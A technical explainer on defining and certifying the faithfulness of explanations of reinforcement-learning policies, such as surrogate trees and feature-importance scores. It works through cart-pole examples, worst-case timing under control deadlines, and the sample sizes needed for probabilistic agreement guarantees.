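# Guarantees that an explanation of a reinforcement-learning policy is faithful, and what they cost in real-time control

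## What is being explained, and what does real-time control demand?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total score. Engineers can use it to build controllers, software that reads sensors and sets motors, valves or brakes, often many times a second. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps sensor readings to an action. The policy is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of numerical weights, and a person can't tell from reading them why it chose a particular action, such as braking a car.

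*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning policies. When the policy is a neural network, the explanation is usually a separate object built after training, and it can be wrong about the policy. A guarantee bounds how wrong the explanation can be and gives the probability that the bound fails. Establishing this guarantee typically requires many extra runs of the policy, and a controller that must act every 20 milliseconds has little computing time to spare.

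### A pole on a cart

A small task illustrates the basic concepts. A cart with a pole hinged to it runs along a short track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page gives the rules of a simulated version. The state, which is all the information the controller has at a given moment, consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller has two actions, pushing left and pushing right, always with the same force. The reward is +1 for every time step. An episode (one attempt) ends when the pole tilts more than 12° from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return, which is the sum of the rewards, therefore equals the number of steps the episode lasts.

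Mathematically, such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a restriction on what counts as a state. For example, the cart's position and the pole's angle alone are not a Markov state, because without the two velocities nobody can tell whether a leaning pole is falling or on its way back up.

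A deterministic policy $\pi$ assigns one action to each state, $\pi(s) = a$. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions, and the controller draws one at random according to them. Early pole-balancing policies were small enough to print as a table. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto divided the four state variables into ranges, which gave 162 regions, and their program learned one push for each. A neural network computes a score or probability for each push from the four variables instead of storing a table.

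Two functions measure how well a policy does. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards when $\pi$ is in control. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the controller takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

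Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) takes $\gamma$ to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* notes that $\gamma$ can be 1 in tasks that always end.

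With $\gamma = 1$, the value of a cart-pole state is the expected number of steps left in the episode under the policy. This value also depends on how many steps remain before the 500-step cap, which the four state variables do not include. When the pole is nearly upright, $Q^\pi$ is almost the same for both pushes, because the next push can undo a bad one. When the pole is tilted far over and falling, one push may lead to recovery and the other to a crash a few steps later. An explanation that gets the action wrong may therefore be harmless in one state, but in another it may miss the only decision that mattered.

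It also matters how often each state comes up. The state distribution of a policy, $d^\pi$, gives the share of time steps $d^\pi(s)$ that the system spends in $s$ while $\pi$ is in control (a density, when the state is continuous). It depends on both the policy and the machine. In an experiment by Selfridge and colleagues, the controller kept the pole within 1° of vertical for 22% of the time. They then added a penalty for being in that band, one tenth of the penalty for failing, and left the task otherwise unchanged. After further learning, the share fell to 8%. States recorded under the old policy would therefore have been the wrong mixture for testing an explanation of the new one.

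### What an explanation of a push looks like

Suppose the network has just pushed the cart to the right, and someone asks why.

One possible answer is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy either everywhere or in a region around the current state. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates of policies, and half of them use decision trees, which are nested if-then questions. For the cart, the tree could be as small as one rule: *"If the pole is swinging to the right, push right; otherwise push left."* Such a rule covers every state, so there are many states where it could be wrong. For example, the network may well push left when the pole leans far to the left and is only drifting back to the right.

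Feature-importance scores are narrower. They divide the credit for the policy's output in one state among the inputs, as in this made-up example: "The pole's angular velocity accounts for 60% of the preference for pushing right, its angle for 30%, and the cart's position and velocity for 5% each." Cheng and colleagues describe several ways to get such scores, including disturbing an input to see how the policy's output changes and computing the gradient of the output with respect to each input. Different methods can give different scores for the same push. A guarantee requires an exact definition of the scores. The Shapley value provides one by defining a feature's score as its average contribution over all subsets of the other features.

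A sufficient feature set is a group of inputs whose values alone determine the action. For example, "With the pole 4° to the right and falling further right at 20° a second, the policy pushes right wherever the cart is and however fast it is moving." Anyone can check this claim by changing the cart's position and velocity and running the network again. The strict form allows no exceptions, while a weaker form allows some, say 5% of cases, which requires specifying how often each cart position and velocity occurs. The set gives no weights, so it leaves open whether angle or angular velocity mattered more. Scores do give weights, but knowing that the cart's velocity got 5% of the credit is not enough to work out what the policy would have done at twice that velocity.

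Saulières classifies surrogates as explanations of a policy, which 176 works in the survey address, and feature importance as an explanation of an action, which 90 address. For a controller, the two differ mainly in timing. An engineer can build a surrogate for the whole policy once and test it for as long as the project allows. Scores and sufficient sets apply to the current state, so they need recomputing every control period as the state changes.

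Engineers can avoid these problems by training a policy that people can read in the first place. The survey counts 54 works that do this, more than it counts for surrogates. If the controller is a short decision tree, the tree is also the explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from the policy. Guarantees of faithfulness matter when engineers have a working network and intend to keep it.

### Periods, deadlines and the worst case

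The OCaml package *fehu*, which uses the same cart-pole parameters as the Farama version, advances its simulation by 0.02 seconds per step and then pauses until it receives the next action, even if computing that action takes a minute. A real pole keeps falling during the computation. Real controllers therefore commonly repeat a cycle of reading the sensors, computing an action and applying it at a fixed interval, called the control period. The deadline is the latest time at which the result is still useful.

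Engineers classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. Missing a hard deadline even once counts as a failure of the whole system. After a soft deadline, a result loses value gradually, as a late frame of video does. Firm deadlines are intermediate, because a late result is worthless but the system survives an occasional miss. Wilhelm's *Static Timing Analysis of Hard Real-Time Systems* gives examples of real limits: a side airbag has to react in under 10 milliseconds, sensors sample the vibration of an aircraft wing every 5 milliseconds, and computations synchronized with a car's crankshaft must finish in under 45 microseconds.

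To meet hard deadlines, engineers need to know the worst-case execution time, or a safe upper bound on it, rather than the average. For example, an explanation routine that takes 8 ms in 99.9% of periods and 25 ms in the rest averages 8.02 ms, which is below a 10 ms limit. At 50 periods a second, however, it exceeds that limit about three times a minute.

Timing a program in tests does not give such a bound. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* (2008) that the longest time measured will in general fall short of the true maximum, because nobody knows which input and which starting state of the processor produce the slowest run. Modern processors make this harder because they keep recently used data in a small fast memory, the cache, and start on instructions before it is clear that the program needs them. The time for a single instruction can therefore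 vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what ran before it. Even assuming the slowest outcome at each step does not always give the slowest run. On one Motorola processor, finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole task slower, because the processor then had time to fetch more instructions down a wrong branch and had to undo that work. Static analysis computes an upper bound without testing, using the program's possible paths and a model of the hardware, but the bound may be well above any time that actually occurs.

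No method can bound the running time of arbitrary programs, since that would solve the halting problem. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that real-time programmers use a restricted style in which every loop has a maximum number of rounds. One pass through a typical neural network performs the same operations whatever the input, so its running time is comparatively easy to bound. Many explanation algorithms instead draw samples until an estimate settles, or search until they find a small enough sufficient set, and they take far longer on some states than on others. To run such an algorithm under a hard deadline, the engineer has to cap it, and the guarantee then has to hold for whatever the algorithm has produced when it reaches the cap.

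Not all of the work has to happen under the deadline, though. Before deployment, engineers can fit a surrogate, compare it with the policy on millions of states, or train an amortised explainer, a second network that outputs explanations in one pass. Within the period, the controller can look something up, run a small model, or query the policy a limited number of times about the current state. After the action, a slower computer can work through a log. Its explanation of the push at 14:03:07.42 can still be correct if someone stored the state and the version of the policy, but it comes too late to change that push.

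### A running example

Some fixed numbers help in comparing methods. The following controller is invented for illustration, and its figures are round on purpose.

- The policy chooses among a handful of discrete actions.
- It acts at 50 Hz, that is, 50 times a second, so the control period is 20 ms.
- Sensing, computing the action and sending it to the motors take up 10 ms of each period. The other 10 ms are free for explanation.
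- One evaluation of the policy takes 0.1 ms. This is a worst-case figure, for evaluations that run one after another.

The explainer can therefore query the policy 10 / 0.1 = 100 times per period, if its own bookkeeping costs nothing.

The rate is realistic for balancing a pole; Selfridge and colleagues also used time steps of a fiftieth of a second. The number of input features is left unspecified, since controllers with four and forty inputs can need very different numbers of evaluations from the same budget of 100. Parallel hardware could raise the total by evaluating several inputs at once, while a shorter time limit would lower it. The crankshaft's limit of 45 microseconds would not leave time for half an evaluation.

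At 0.1 ms per evaluation, the same processor could run 288 million evaluations in eight hours before deployment, compared with 100 in a single control period.

### Who is waiting for the explanation?

Saulières lists domain experts, developers and laypeople as possible users of policy explanations. For a controller, it is more useful to ask how long the user can wait for an explanation.

A run-time monitor, software that checks the controller while it runs, needs explanations soonest. To block any action that rests mainly on a sensor known to be faulty, for example, it needs the explanation before the action reaches the motors, and so within the current control period. If the controller holds the action back until the check is complete, a late explanation also delays the action, so the explainer has the same hard deadline as the controller. A less strict design gives the explainer a fixed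 amount of processor time and switches to a simple backup controller when that time runs out. The explainer's deadline is then only firm, and missing it means that the backup runs for one period.

A human operator who can take over works more slowly than the controller. People need at least about 0.2 seconds to react, which is ten periods of the running example, and they can't read 50 explanations a second. An operator can instead use a surrogate studied in advance, or an alarm with a short reason attached. The deadline for the alarm is the time until harm becomes unavoidable, minus the time the operator needs to read, decide and act. That may leave several seconds, and an explanation that arrives late in that window still has some value.

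An investigator working after an accident has days or months, which is enough time for the most computationally intensive methods. The investigation is limited instead by what was recorded. If the log holds only every tenth state, or if an update has overwritten the network's weights, later computation will not recover why the controller acted as it did. When the policy is stochastic, the log must also include the action the controller sampled.

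## What does it mean for an explanation of a policy to be faithful?

An explanation of a policy is faithful if it accurately represents how the policy behaves. This definition is too loose to guarantee. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three published formulas for faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A guarantee therefore has to specify a formula. It also has to specify how often each state occurs, because an explanation can match the policy in common states and fail in rare ones.

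### Matching the action

For a surrogate $\hat\pi$ of a deterministic policy $\pi$, the simplest measure is action agreement, the share of states in which both choose the same action:

$$A(\hat\pi) = \Pr_{s \sim d}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big].$$

Here $d$ is a state distribution that the engineer has to choose. It would be $d^\pi$, the distribution of states visited when the network is in control, if the goal is to learn what the network does in normal operation, or $d^{\hat\pi}$ if the plan is to put the surrogate in control. The two can differ a lot, since a surrogate's mistakes can steer the system into states that the network never reaches.

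For a stochastic policy, comparing single sampled actions doesn't work. Two identical policies that each push right with probability one half would match in only half of the draws. The comparison has to be between the probabilities, for example through the total variation distance:

$$D(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big|.$$

The distance between the policy's and the surrogate's action distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. If the policy pushes right with probability 0.51 and the surrogate with 0.49, the distance is only 0.02, although their most likely actions differ. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.99, the most likely action is the same, but the distance is 0.48. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the two almost never match exactly. *ORCAID* (2026), which builds rule-based surrogates for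 such policies, uses the mean squared error between the two actions instead.

### Matching the return

All of these formulas treat a wrong push with the pole upright as no better than a wrong push that drops it. The value gap measures the consequences instead. It is the difference $J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $J$ is the expected return from the start of an episode. A lemma by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, shows how the gap builds up over an episode of $T$ steps:

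$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{\hat\pi}}\Big[V_t^{\pi}(s) - Q_t^{\pi}\big(s, \hat\pi(s)\big)\Big].$$

The states come from $d_t^{\hat\pi}$, the distribution at step $t$ when the surrogate is in control. The bracketed term is the loss from taking the surrogate's action once and then following the explained policy. It is zero wherever the two policies agree. Where they disagree, it can be very small or very large, and it is negative if the surrogate picks the better action. Action agreement counts each disagreement as one mismatch, regardless of the size or sign of the loss.

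Bastani and colleagues built a small decision process in which the two measures give opposite verdicts. The states lie on a line and the system starts in the middle. Suppose that there are 99 states on each side, which in their construction goes with a limit of 300 steps. One state short of the left end there is a way down, and taking it earns 300. Reaching the right end earns slightly less, say 299.5. Nothing else earns anything. The original policy walks left for 98 steps and then goes down. Now compare two very simple surrogates, one that always goes left and one that always goes right:

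| Surrogate | States passed through in which it matches the original | Return (original: 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 99 of 100 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 100 | 299.5 |

The left-going surrogate makes only one mistake, walking past the way down, but loses all of its reward. The right-going surrogate does the opposite of the original policy almost all the way and loses only half a point. Measuring agreement only over the states that the original visits doesn't help, because the left-going surrogate then agrees in 98 of 99 states and the right-going one in none. Lengthening the line can bring the worthless left-going surrogate's agreement arbitrarily close to 100%.

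A surrogate that agrees with a trained network more often than another surrogate does can still earn a lower return. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted several surrogates to policies for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. For one policy, a decision tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which picks the action from weighted sums of the inputs, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one.

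That is sensible for someone who will let the surrogate fly the spacecraft. But for someone who wants to know what the network does, a surrogate that gets twice the return is also a bad match, because it must be acting differently in the situations where the network does poorly. *So Tell Me About Your Policy*, a 2025 paper on extracting readable policies, states that its aim with linear surrogates is to find the linear policy most similar to the original, not the best linear policy. Its training objective therefore combines a term for lost return with a term for differences in action probabilities.

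A value gap of zero can also be weak evidence of faithfulness, because many different policies reach the maximum score on an easy task. On a version of cart-pole with a maximum score of 200, Bastani and colleagues extracted a one-question decision tree that earned the full 200. But one policy may hold the pole still while another rocks it gently from side to side, and both earn the same return.

### Matching within a region

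A local explanation describes a policy only in a region of states, while a surrogate describes the whole policy. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a pair $(R_s, g_s)$, where $R_s$ is a region containing the state $s$ and $g_s$ is a simple rule for the states in that region. For the cart, the region could be "pole between 3° and 5° to the right and falling further right", with the rule "push right". The paper's definitions are for classifiers with two possible outputs, such as a deterministic cart-pole policy, but the same formulas apply with more actions. The state distribution $d$ replaces the paper's data distribution.

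The local loss is the share of states in the region where the rule gets the action wrong:

$$L(s) = \Pr_{s' \sim d}\big[g_s(s') \neq \pi(s') \,\big|\, s' \in R_s\big].$$

This describes one explanation. To judge a method that produces an explanation for every state, one could average the local loss, but the average hides a difference that matters. A method with a loss of 1% everywhere has the same average as one that is perfect in 98% of states and no better than a coin toss in the other 2%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg instead ask the user to set a threshold $\gamma$ for an acceptable local loss, and then measure how often the method fails to stay below it:

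$$L_\gamma = \Pr_{s \sim d}\big[L(s) \geq \gamma\big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the uniformly mediocre method scores 0 and the other scores 0.02. A guarantee now has to state two error rates, one inside each region and one across regions.

A low local loss may reflect a good rule or just a small region. If the region contains only the current state, the rule "do what the policy just did" has a local loss of zero but explains nothing. If the region is the whole state space, the rule has to replace the entire network, and if it succeeds there is little reason to keep the network. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the general trade-off, in which a surrogate that covers a smaller region can achieve higher fidelity without becoming more complex.

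For this reason the size of the region has to appear next to the loss. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure it by the local mass, the probability that a state drawn from $d$ falls in the region:

$$\Lambda(s) = \Pr_{s' \sim d}\big[s' \in R_s\big].$$

The locality of a method is the smallest local mass it produces for any state that can occur. Nobody knows the ideal mass, so we can't assume that a larger one is better, but users can judge from the locality how useful an explanation is. The controller in the running example acts 180,000 times an hour, so a rule whose region has a mass of one in a million applies, on average, once every five and a half hours. An operator can't learn much from such a rule. Small regions are also harder for outsiders to check, because few recorded states fall inside them. Since a single tiny region can determine the locality, it would help to report the typical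 mass as well.

Some methods make the loss zero by construction, so only the size of the region they cover is left to assess. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) works with discrete states and searches outwards from the current one for the connected region in which the policy takes the same action. The rule that the policy takes this action is therefore exactly right everywhere in the region. A small region reflects the policy itself, which changes its action after a slight disturbance.

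### When one action dominates

Action agreement has a similar loophole. Qian and colleagues used the A2C algorithm to train one of their policies for the video game MsPacman, and the policy took the same action in all 173,506 states of its recorded run. The tree they extracted is a single leaf that always gives this action, so it agrees with the policy perfectly, but they rightly say that this result is uninformative.

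If a driving policy brakes in 1% of control periods, a surrogate that never brakes agrees with it 99% of the time but is wrong every time the policy brakes. A simple remedy is to report the share $p$ of the policy's most common action alongside the agreement $A$, and to compute $(A - p)/(1 - p)$. This score is 0 for a surrogate that always picks the most common action and 1 for one that always matches the policy. In the driving example, a surrogate with 99.2% agreement scores 0.2. Another remedy is to report agreement separately for each action.

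The same caution applies to other things an explanation predicts. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarises agents as graphs of grouped states and scores each graph on several measures. One agent could switch between a policy for the task and a separate safety policy. Its graph identified the policy in charge in 94.7% of cases but predicted the action in only 31.7%. The paper explains that the task policy took most of this agent's actions, so always answering "the task policy" would probably have scored well too.

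### Removing what supposedly matters

Feature-importance scores don't predict an action, so neither agreement nor local loss applies to them. In the usual test, which Cheng and colleagues describe in their survey, researchers disturb the inputs or time steps that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's return falls. A larger fall for the same number of disturbances counts as higher fidelity. The reverse test disturbs everything marked as unimportant, which should have little effect.

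Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, apply this to time steps. They train a second network that replaces the policy's action with a random one wherever this does little harm to the return, and the steps it leaves alone are the important ones. To test the result, they randomise the actions in the most important stretch of an episode and compute

$$\log\frac{d}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L},$$

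where $d$ is the resulting change in reward, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, $l$ the length of the stretch and $L$ the length of the episode (this $d$ is not the state distribution). If randomising a tenth of the episode causes half of the maximum damage, the score is $\log 5$, about 1.6. The test uses the same intervention as the training, so a method built this way has a head start. The score is also only an estimate from some episodes. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related complaint about EDGE, an earlier method for finding influential steps, which comes with no statistical guarantee on its accuracy.

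For input features, the fall in return when an input is hidden is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because it shows which inputs matter for success rather than which inputs determined the action. Suppose the pole is nearly upright and the network pushes right because of the angular velocity. An explanation that gives angular velocity all the credit is correct. Hiding that input for one step reverses the push, but the next push corrects for this and the return stays the same. The test would then mark the correct explanation as unfaithful.

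One can avoid this by measuring the change in the policy's output instead of the return. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of pushing right given the inputs $x$, and let $\phi$ be the vector of importance scores. The infidelity measure, one of the three that Shanklin and colleagues compare, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

It subtracts a random disturbance $I$ from the inputs, uses the scores to predict how far the output will drop, and squares the error of that prediction. The other two measures apply to a selected group of features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after deleting the group, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, and should be small.

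An invented example shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict even when both are calculated correctly. The policy pushes right with probability 0.9 when it has all its inputs. With only the angle, only the angular velocity, or only those two, the probability is 0.8. Cart velocity adds 0.1 if at least one of them is present, but by itself leaves the probability at 0.5. Keeping only the angle lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, while keeping only the cart velocity lowers it to 0.5, so the angle explains the push better by sufficiency. Deleting the angle doesn't change the probability, because angular velocity has the same effect, but deleting the cart velocity lowers it to 0.8, so the cart velocity explains the push better by comprehensiveness.

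Deleting a sensor reading means replacing it with another number. The resulting combination of readings may never occur on the real machine, so the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the network behaves in normal operation.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A surrogate can match every action a policy takes and still give the wrong reasons for them. *How do I fool you?* (2019) demonstrates this with a classifier that relies on race and gender. The paper's misleading explanation of the classifier mentions neither and instead uses a person's earlier time in jail and missed court dates. Because such features are correlated with race and gender, an explanation can reach high fidelity while using none of the features the model uses.

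Redundant sensors create the same problem in a controller. A cart might have two sensors for the pole's angular velocity, with the network using only sensor A and the surrogate tree using only sensor B. As long as both sensors work, their readings are nearly identical, and so are the actions. If A gets stuck at zero, the network acts on a false reading while the tree's output stays correct. A monitor that relies on the tree would find no dependence on A and allow the network's push. Samples from normal operation wouldn't reveal the mistake, however many there were, because the two sensors never disagree there. An engineer has to change one reading without the other to find it.

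Even that only establishes which inputs the policy depends on. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard, where an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. The formulas above all compare inputs with outputs or returns, so none of them can certify that an explanation matches the internal mechanisms.

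A surrogate can also have properties that the policy lacks. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a bouncing ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. They then used VIPER, their algorithm for turning network policies into trees, to extract a tree with 31 nodes. Both scored a perfect 250, which for the network was an average over 50 games. Using an automated solver, they found that the tree can still lose. If the ball starts near the edge, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. The original network did not have this fault. After adding one node to the tree, they used the solver to prove that it never loses. They had no such proof for the network and say that it may lose in other cases.

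For Bastani and colleagues this is no drawback, because they want to use the tree as the controller. But someone using the tree to explain the network would first have reported a fault that the network doesn't have, and later a guarantee that nobody has established for the network. Even high agreement between the two doesn't extend the guarantee to the network. If they agree in 99.9% of states, the shares of states in which they move left can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. But "never loses" covers every possible game, and the network may lose a game because of what it does in the remaining 0.1% of states.

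### Is fidelity the right thing to want?

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, argues that high fidelity to a model can miss what makes the model good. He trained networks to predict numbers, fitted a linear surrogate $g$ to each network $f$, and measured fidelity as the share of the variance in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

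On data about medical insurance costs, the surrogate reached a fidelity of 0.92. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in the actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on the data accounted for 78%. The surrogate accounted for only 67%, so it predicted costs less well than the linear model despite closely matching the network.

That shortfall is oddly large, and some of it may come from how the models were fitted or how the data were split. If all three models were exact least-squares fits judged on the same data, the surrogate could do worse than the direct linear model only if the network's errors followed a linear pattern. To explain a shortfall this large, about 85% of the network's squared error would have to follow that pattern, and a simple linear correction would remove that part of the error.

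His experiment on Californian house prices doesn't depend on this. He trained on districts with middling incomes and tested on the richest tenth. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, even though the network predicted prices less accurately in the rich group. The surrogate's price predictions were worse than the network's in the middle group but better in the rich group.

These are regression networks, not policies, but the surrogate that always goes left also shows, for control, that fidelity is no evidence of competence. Fidelity may still be the right measure for an explanation, and Eshbaugh himself accepts that high-fidelity surrogates are informative about the model's behaviour. If a controller is bad at landing, a faithful explanation should reproduce the bad landings, because a surrogate that lands well would be no use to an investigator.

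Fidelity is also useful because it lets people predict the policy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper about language models explaining their own answers, proposes judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Action agreement and local loss measure something close to this, but they assume the observer applies the rule without error.

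Shanklin and colleagues think measures of faithfulness can conflict without the idea itself being confused. In their view, the word leaves some choices open, such as which inputs to compare and what counts as a match, and the purpose of the explanation can often settle them. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. For a controller, an operator who has to anticipate the next push needs an explanation with high action agreement, reported separately for the states in which a wrong push has serious consequences. A monitor that looks for actions based on a faulty sensor needs an explanation that someone has tested by changing that sensor's reading. Even 99.9% agreement in normal operation is not enough for that purpose.

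## What does a probabilistic guarantee promise, and how many samples does it take?

When states are continuous, engineers usually can't compare a surrogate with the policy in all of them. They estimate action agreement from a sample of states, and an unlucky sample can make a poor surrogate look good. A probabilistic guarantee therefore states that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the surrogate agrees with the policy on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of states. If $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, we can be 99% confident that the surrogate picks the policy's action in at least 99% of states.

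### What the two percentages refer to

The error tolerance $\varepsilon$ is a share of states under the chosen distribution $d$. At the running example's 180,000 actions an hour, a tolerance of 1% allows 1,800 wrong predictions an hour. These can occur at any time, including the few seconds when a wrong prediction matters most.

The failure probability $\delta$ belongs to the test. Before drawing any test states, the engineer fixes the policy, the surrogate, the distribution, $\varepsilon$, the number of test states $n$ and the rule for passing. The true agreement $A(\hat\pi)$ is then a definite number, though nobody knows it, and only the test states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are random. The guarantee limits how often a bad surrogate gets through:

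$$\Pr_{s_1,\dots,s_n \sim d}\big[\hat\pi \text{ passes the test}\big] \le \delta \quad \text{whenever } A(\hat\pi) < 1-\varepsilon.$$

With 99% confidence, the test passes a surrogate that falls short of the required agreement at most 1% of the time, but the probability that a surrogate which has passed is good can be lower than 99%. If a team tests 1,000 surrogates that all fall just short of 99% agreement, about ten may pass, and all ten certificates will be false.

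Other results use $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for different things. In reinforcement-learning theory, an algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it outputs a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition, which is about how good the policy is and involves no explanation.

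Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, come closer. They extract decision trees from models they can only query, including a cart-pole controller, and prove that with enough samples the tree is "$(\varepsilon, \delta)$-exact". But this means agreement with the tree their procedure would build from unlimited data, which may itself match the policy badly. On the mountain-car task, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, their tree matched the controller in 81.3% of test states. The theorem also gives no sample size, and its states come from a distribution fitted to the training data, which may differ from the distribution of states the policy visits.

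### Every state, and the state at hand

No amount of sampling can establish that the surrogate and the policy agree in every state. If they differ in one state in a billion, a test of a million sampled states will almost certainly find no disagreement. A claim about every state needs a proof or an exhaustive search, such as STACHE's search through the discrete states around the current one.

A question about one particular push is a question about one state. If the policy and its surrogate are both deterministic, they either agree in that state or they don't, so 99% is not the probability that they agree there. A monitor can check by running both, which takes a single evaluation of the policy. Checking whether the surrogate also matches the policy in similar states is harder.

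A guarantee over the whole distribution can leave the error in a small region only loosely bounded. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits an explanation's overall error into the error inside a region and the error outside it, each weighted by its probability. If the overall error is at most $\varepsilon$ and the region has probability $\Lambda$, the error inside the region is at most $\varepsilon / \Lambda$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a surrogate may be wrong in up to 20% of a region that holds 5% of the states, and in all of a region that holds 1%. In Eshbaugh's house-price experiment, the surrogate's fidelity fell from about 0.65 to 0.289 in the poorest districts, which had been left out of the training data.

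Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, test the region directly by looking for the largest box around an input in which a local explanation's fidelity stays above a chosen threshold. In the simplest version, their algorithm queries the model at $Q$ random points in a box and certifies the box if fidelity doesn't fall below the threshold at any of them. Let $p$ be the share of the box where fidelity is within a chosen margin of its lowest value. The chance that all $Q$ points miss this part is at most $e^{-Qp}$. If $p$ is 1%, 461 queries bring the chance down to 1%, but if $p$ is one in a million, it takes 4.6 million. Nobody knows $p$ beforehand, so it has to be estimated. The paper deals with predictive models, but the argument needs only queries and would also work for a deterministic policy.

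### Estimating the agreement

For the whole distribution, let $X_i = 1$ if surrogate and policy agree in test state $s_i$, and $X_i = 0$ otherwise. The observed agreement $\hat A$ is the average of the $X_i$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from the true value, provided that the $X_i$ are independent and lie between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat A - A| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2 e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

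Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives $2n\varepsilon^2 = \ln(2/\delta)$, and so

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ this is $5.298 / 0.0002$, or about 26,500 states. The margin of error is $\varepsilon$, so if the surrogate agrees in 95% of the test states, its true agreement lies between 94% and 96%, with 99% confidence. To certify 99% agreement from this many states, the engineer would have to observe 100% agreement.

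The number of states needed depends much more on $\varepsilon$ than on $\delta$. Lowering $\delta$ from 1% to one in a million takes fewer than three times as many states, but halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many. In the running example, 26,500 evaluations of the policy take less than three seconds, and the 288 million that fit into eight hours would reduce the margin to about 0.01 percentage points. Collecting the states may take longer. The controller passes through 26,500 states in under nine minutes, but successive states are not independent.

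### When the test finds no disagreement

Suppose the surrogate agrees with the policy in every test state. If its true agreement were below $1-\varepsilon$, the chance of this would be less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The engineer therefore needs $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ turns the inequality round. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, 459 states are enough.

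This takes fewer samples because it addresses a narrower question. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any level of agreement, including 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. When disagreements are rare, results vary little, and a 1% disagreement rate would show up within a few hundred states. The difference grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this approach takes 4,603 samples and Hoeffding's inequality takes about 2.6 million, because the first count grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon$ and the second with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

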